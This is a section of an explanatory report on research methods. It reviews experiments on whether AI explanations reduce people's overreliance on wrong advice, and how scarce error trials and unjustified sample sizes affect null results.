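In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious language model that was wrong on half of them. The model's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each person saw one correct and one wrong answer in each of the four combinations.

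| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 6.7 points. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be a rise of about 2 to 11 points. Collecting more data of the same kind would be very unlikely to reveal a useful reduction.

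The experiment could also detect a real improvement. Without explanations, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of correct ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (*p* = 0.002). A comparison known to produce an effect, sometimes called a positive control, makes a disappointing result for another feature much easier to interpret.

These conclusions depend on the materials, though. Kim and colleagues used only 12 questions, chosen because fewer than half of pilot participants answered them correctly. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that work out to about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent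 ones and about 73% of those with no explanation. A study with more contradictory explanations might have found that explanations reduce overreliance.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce people's tendency to follow wrong advice and sometimes increased it, but they often improved overall accuracy and shortened completion times. This can happen if explanations mainly persuade people to accept correct advice. A study could miss a reduction in overreliance when errors are rare, but the rarity of errors doesn't readily explain a significant increase.

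The experiment with planted errors that AuntMinnieEurope reported is a counterexample. Radiologists followed the AI's wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 with them. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without (95% interval 0.44 to 0.71). Studies with many errors can therefore show that explanations help in one task and harm in another.

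### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two fraud detection experiments give unusually direct evidence of how the share of rare cases affects a study's result. In both, the same three professional analysts reviewed real online purchases that were hard for a fraud model to classify. They saw a risk score, sometimes with an explanation listing the six features that had influenced it most. Because the model gave a score instead of recommending a decision, these studies don't measure overreliance as defined here. The rare cases were frauds, and the corresponding failure was approving a fraudulent purchase.

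The first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) raised the share of fraudulent transactions to 50%. Analysts were right on 62% of transactions when they saw only the transaction data, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and 57% to 60% when they saw the data, the score and one of three types of explanation. The differences between seeing the score with and without an explanation were not significant.

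The researchers chose 300 transactions for each type of explanation to detect differences of 15 points, about twice the size of those they observed. Pooling the three types gives an improvement of about 7 points over the score alone. If every decision were independent, that difference would have a *p*-value of about 0.06, below their threshold of 0.10. This calculation was made after the fact and ignores differences between analysts, so it doesn't establish a benefit, but it shows that the null result ruled out little.

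Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate of 15%. They also let analysts escalate suspicious transactions to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and measured the money lost through wrong decisions. They say the earlier study found that explanations significantly increased accuracy, although Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase was not significant.

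This study used 500 transactions per condition, more than the first study, but only about 75 were frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three types of explanation, but none of these differences was significant. Even at the 0.10 threshold, a comparison between one explanation and the score alone had 80% power only to detect differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

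This null result is still evidence against a large benefit, because the estimates are in the opposite direction. Pooled across the three types of explanation, the share of frauds caught fell by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 3, again assuming independent decisions. The study could easily have missed a harmful effect, but a useful improvement is unlikely. The result for decision time, which uses all 500 transactions, was clearer, as two of the three types made analysts significantly slower.

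The analysts always saw the score alone before seeing explanations, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The score itself lowered accuracy in the first experiment but raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificially high fraud rate may have hurt performance in the first experiment because analysts expected fraud to be rarer. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess.

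*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) cites the second fraud experiment to argue that existing explanation methods are not useful for decisions. That is a very broad conclusion to draw from three analysts and 75 frauds per condition. The paper's second example is stronger. Participants in a simplified paper-reviewer matching task made significantly worse decisions with highlights from popular explanation methods. Highlights the researchers designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents, improved decisions. The experiment was therefore sensitive enough to detect both harm and help.

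### Which null results scarce errors can explain

A reader can judge whether scarce errors explain a finding of no difference by comparing the study's power with the power the same participants would have given with unlimited error trials. In the running example, 30 people per group who each see two errors give 34% power to detect a 15-point benefit. With unlimited errors, the same people would give 83%, so the shortage of errors is the main problem. With 12 people per group, roughly the size of the groups in the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, even unlimited errors would give only 45%, so that study was limited mainly by its number of participants.

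Scarce errors are a good explanation for a null result when a study has enough people, each person sees only a few errors, and the interval for overreliance includes a worthwhile benefit. They are also a good explanation when the researchers measured only overall accuracy with a highly reliable system. Adding error trials won't help if the study has very few distinct errors.

Rare errors can't explain why people in the Theta experiment accepted more wrong answers when they saw explanations, or why highlights made the paper-matching decisions worse. They also can't explain why the fuller display did not noticeably improve error detection in the first vehicle experiment, which had 80% power to detect a change of about three points. The display may have had a very small effect there, but a 15-point improvement is not plausible.

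Studies in which the system failed often can't show whether the same explanations help with a system that almost never fails.

### How researchers justify their samples

Most published studies give readers little help in telling these cases apart. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies of explanations published between January 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 194 (88%) gave neither a statistical reason for their sample size nor a practical one, such as a limited budget. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis.

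Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. Of the 220 papers, 150 drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 127 of those did not justify their sample size. Only 11 of the 220 described their research as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the lack of justification.

The review concerns the number of participants, so even its better examples may have had too few error trials, especially if their sample sizes were based on a default effect size. Kim et al. and Vasconcelos et al. instead based their power analyses on pilot data from their own tasks. This accounts for the number of errors if the pilot has the same design as the main study.

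*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers and found that most of the user studies in them could not be reproduced from what the papers reported. Most also lacked a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Without a baseline, a study can't show whether explanations help. A placebo shows whether any effect comes from an explanation's content or merely from its presence. Amarasinghe and colleagues showed analysts randomly chosen features as a placebo, and the analysts performed similarly with these and with real explanations.

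### What a paper should report

Readers can interpret a null result if the paper reports a few numbers that researchers already have or can easily calculate.

| What to report | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Number of people and error trials per person in each condition | Whether the study needed more people, more errors or both |
| Number of distinct error items, and how many people saw each | Whether the result could apply to other errors |
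| Overreliance and wrongful rejection rates in each condition, with intervals for the differences | Whether people judged recommendations better or only became more trusting or suspicious |
| Smallest difference in overreliance the study had 80% power to detect | Whether the study could have found a benefit worth having |

Researchers should calculate the last figure from the design and the variability of the scores. Some calculate power from the effect they observed, but this gives no information beyond the *p*-value. That method will always make a study with a non-significant result seem to have had low power, whether the explanation works or not.

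For the study at the start of this section, a report might read as follows:

> Each group had 30 people, who each judged 38 correct recommendations and two wrong ones drawn at random from 40 different errors. Overreliance was 48% without the explanation and 40% with it, a fall of 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 11). People rejected 5% of correct recommendations without the explanation and 6% with it, a rise of 1 point (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 4). The study had 80% power to detect a 27-point difference in overreliance.

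Before collecting data, the researchers should also have stated the smallest benefit they would consider worthwhile. If that was 10 points, the report shows that the study could neither establish nor rule out such a benefit. Publishing the individual responses, labeled by person and item, would let others combine them with data from similar studies.
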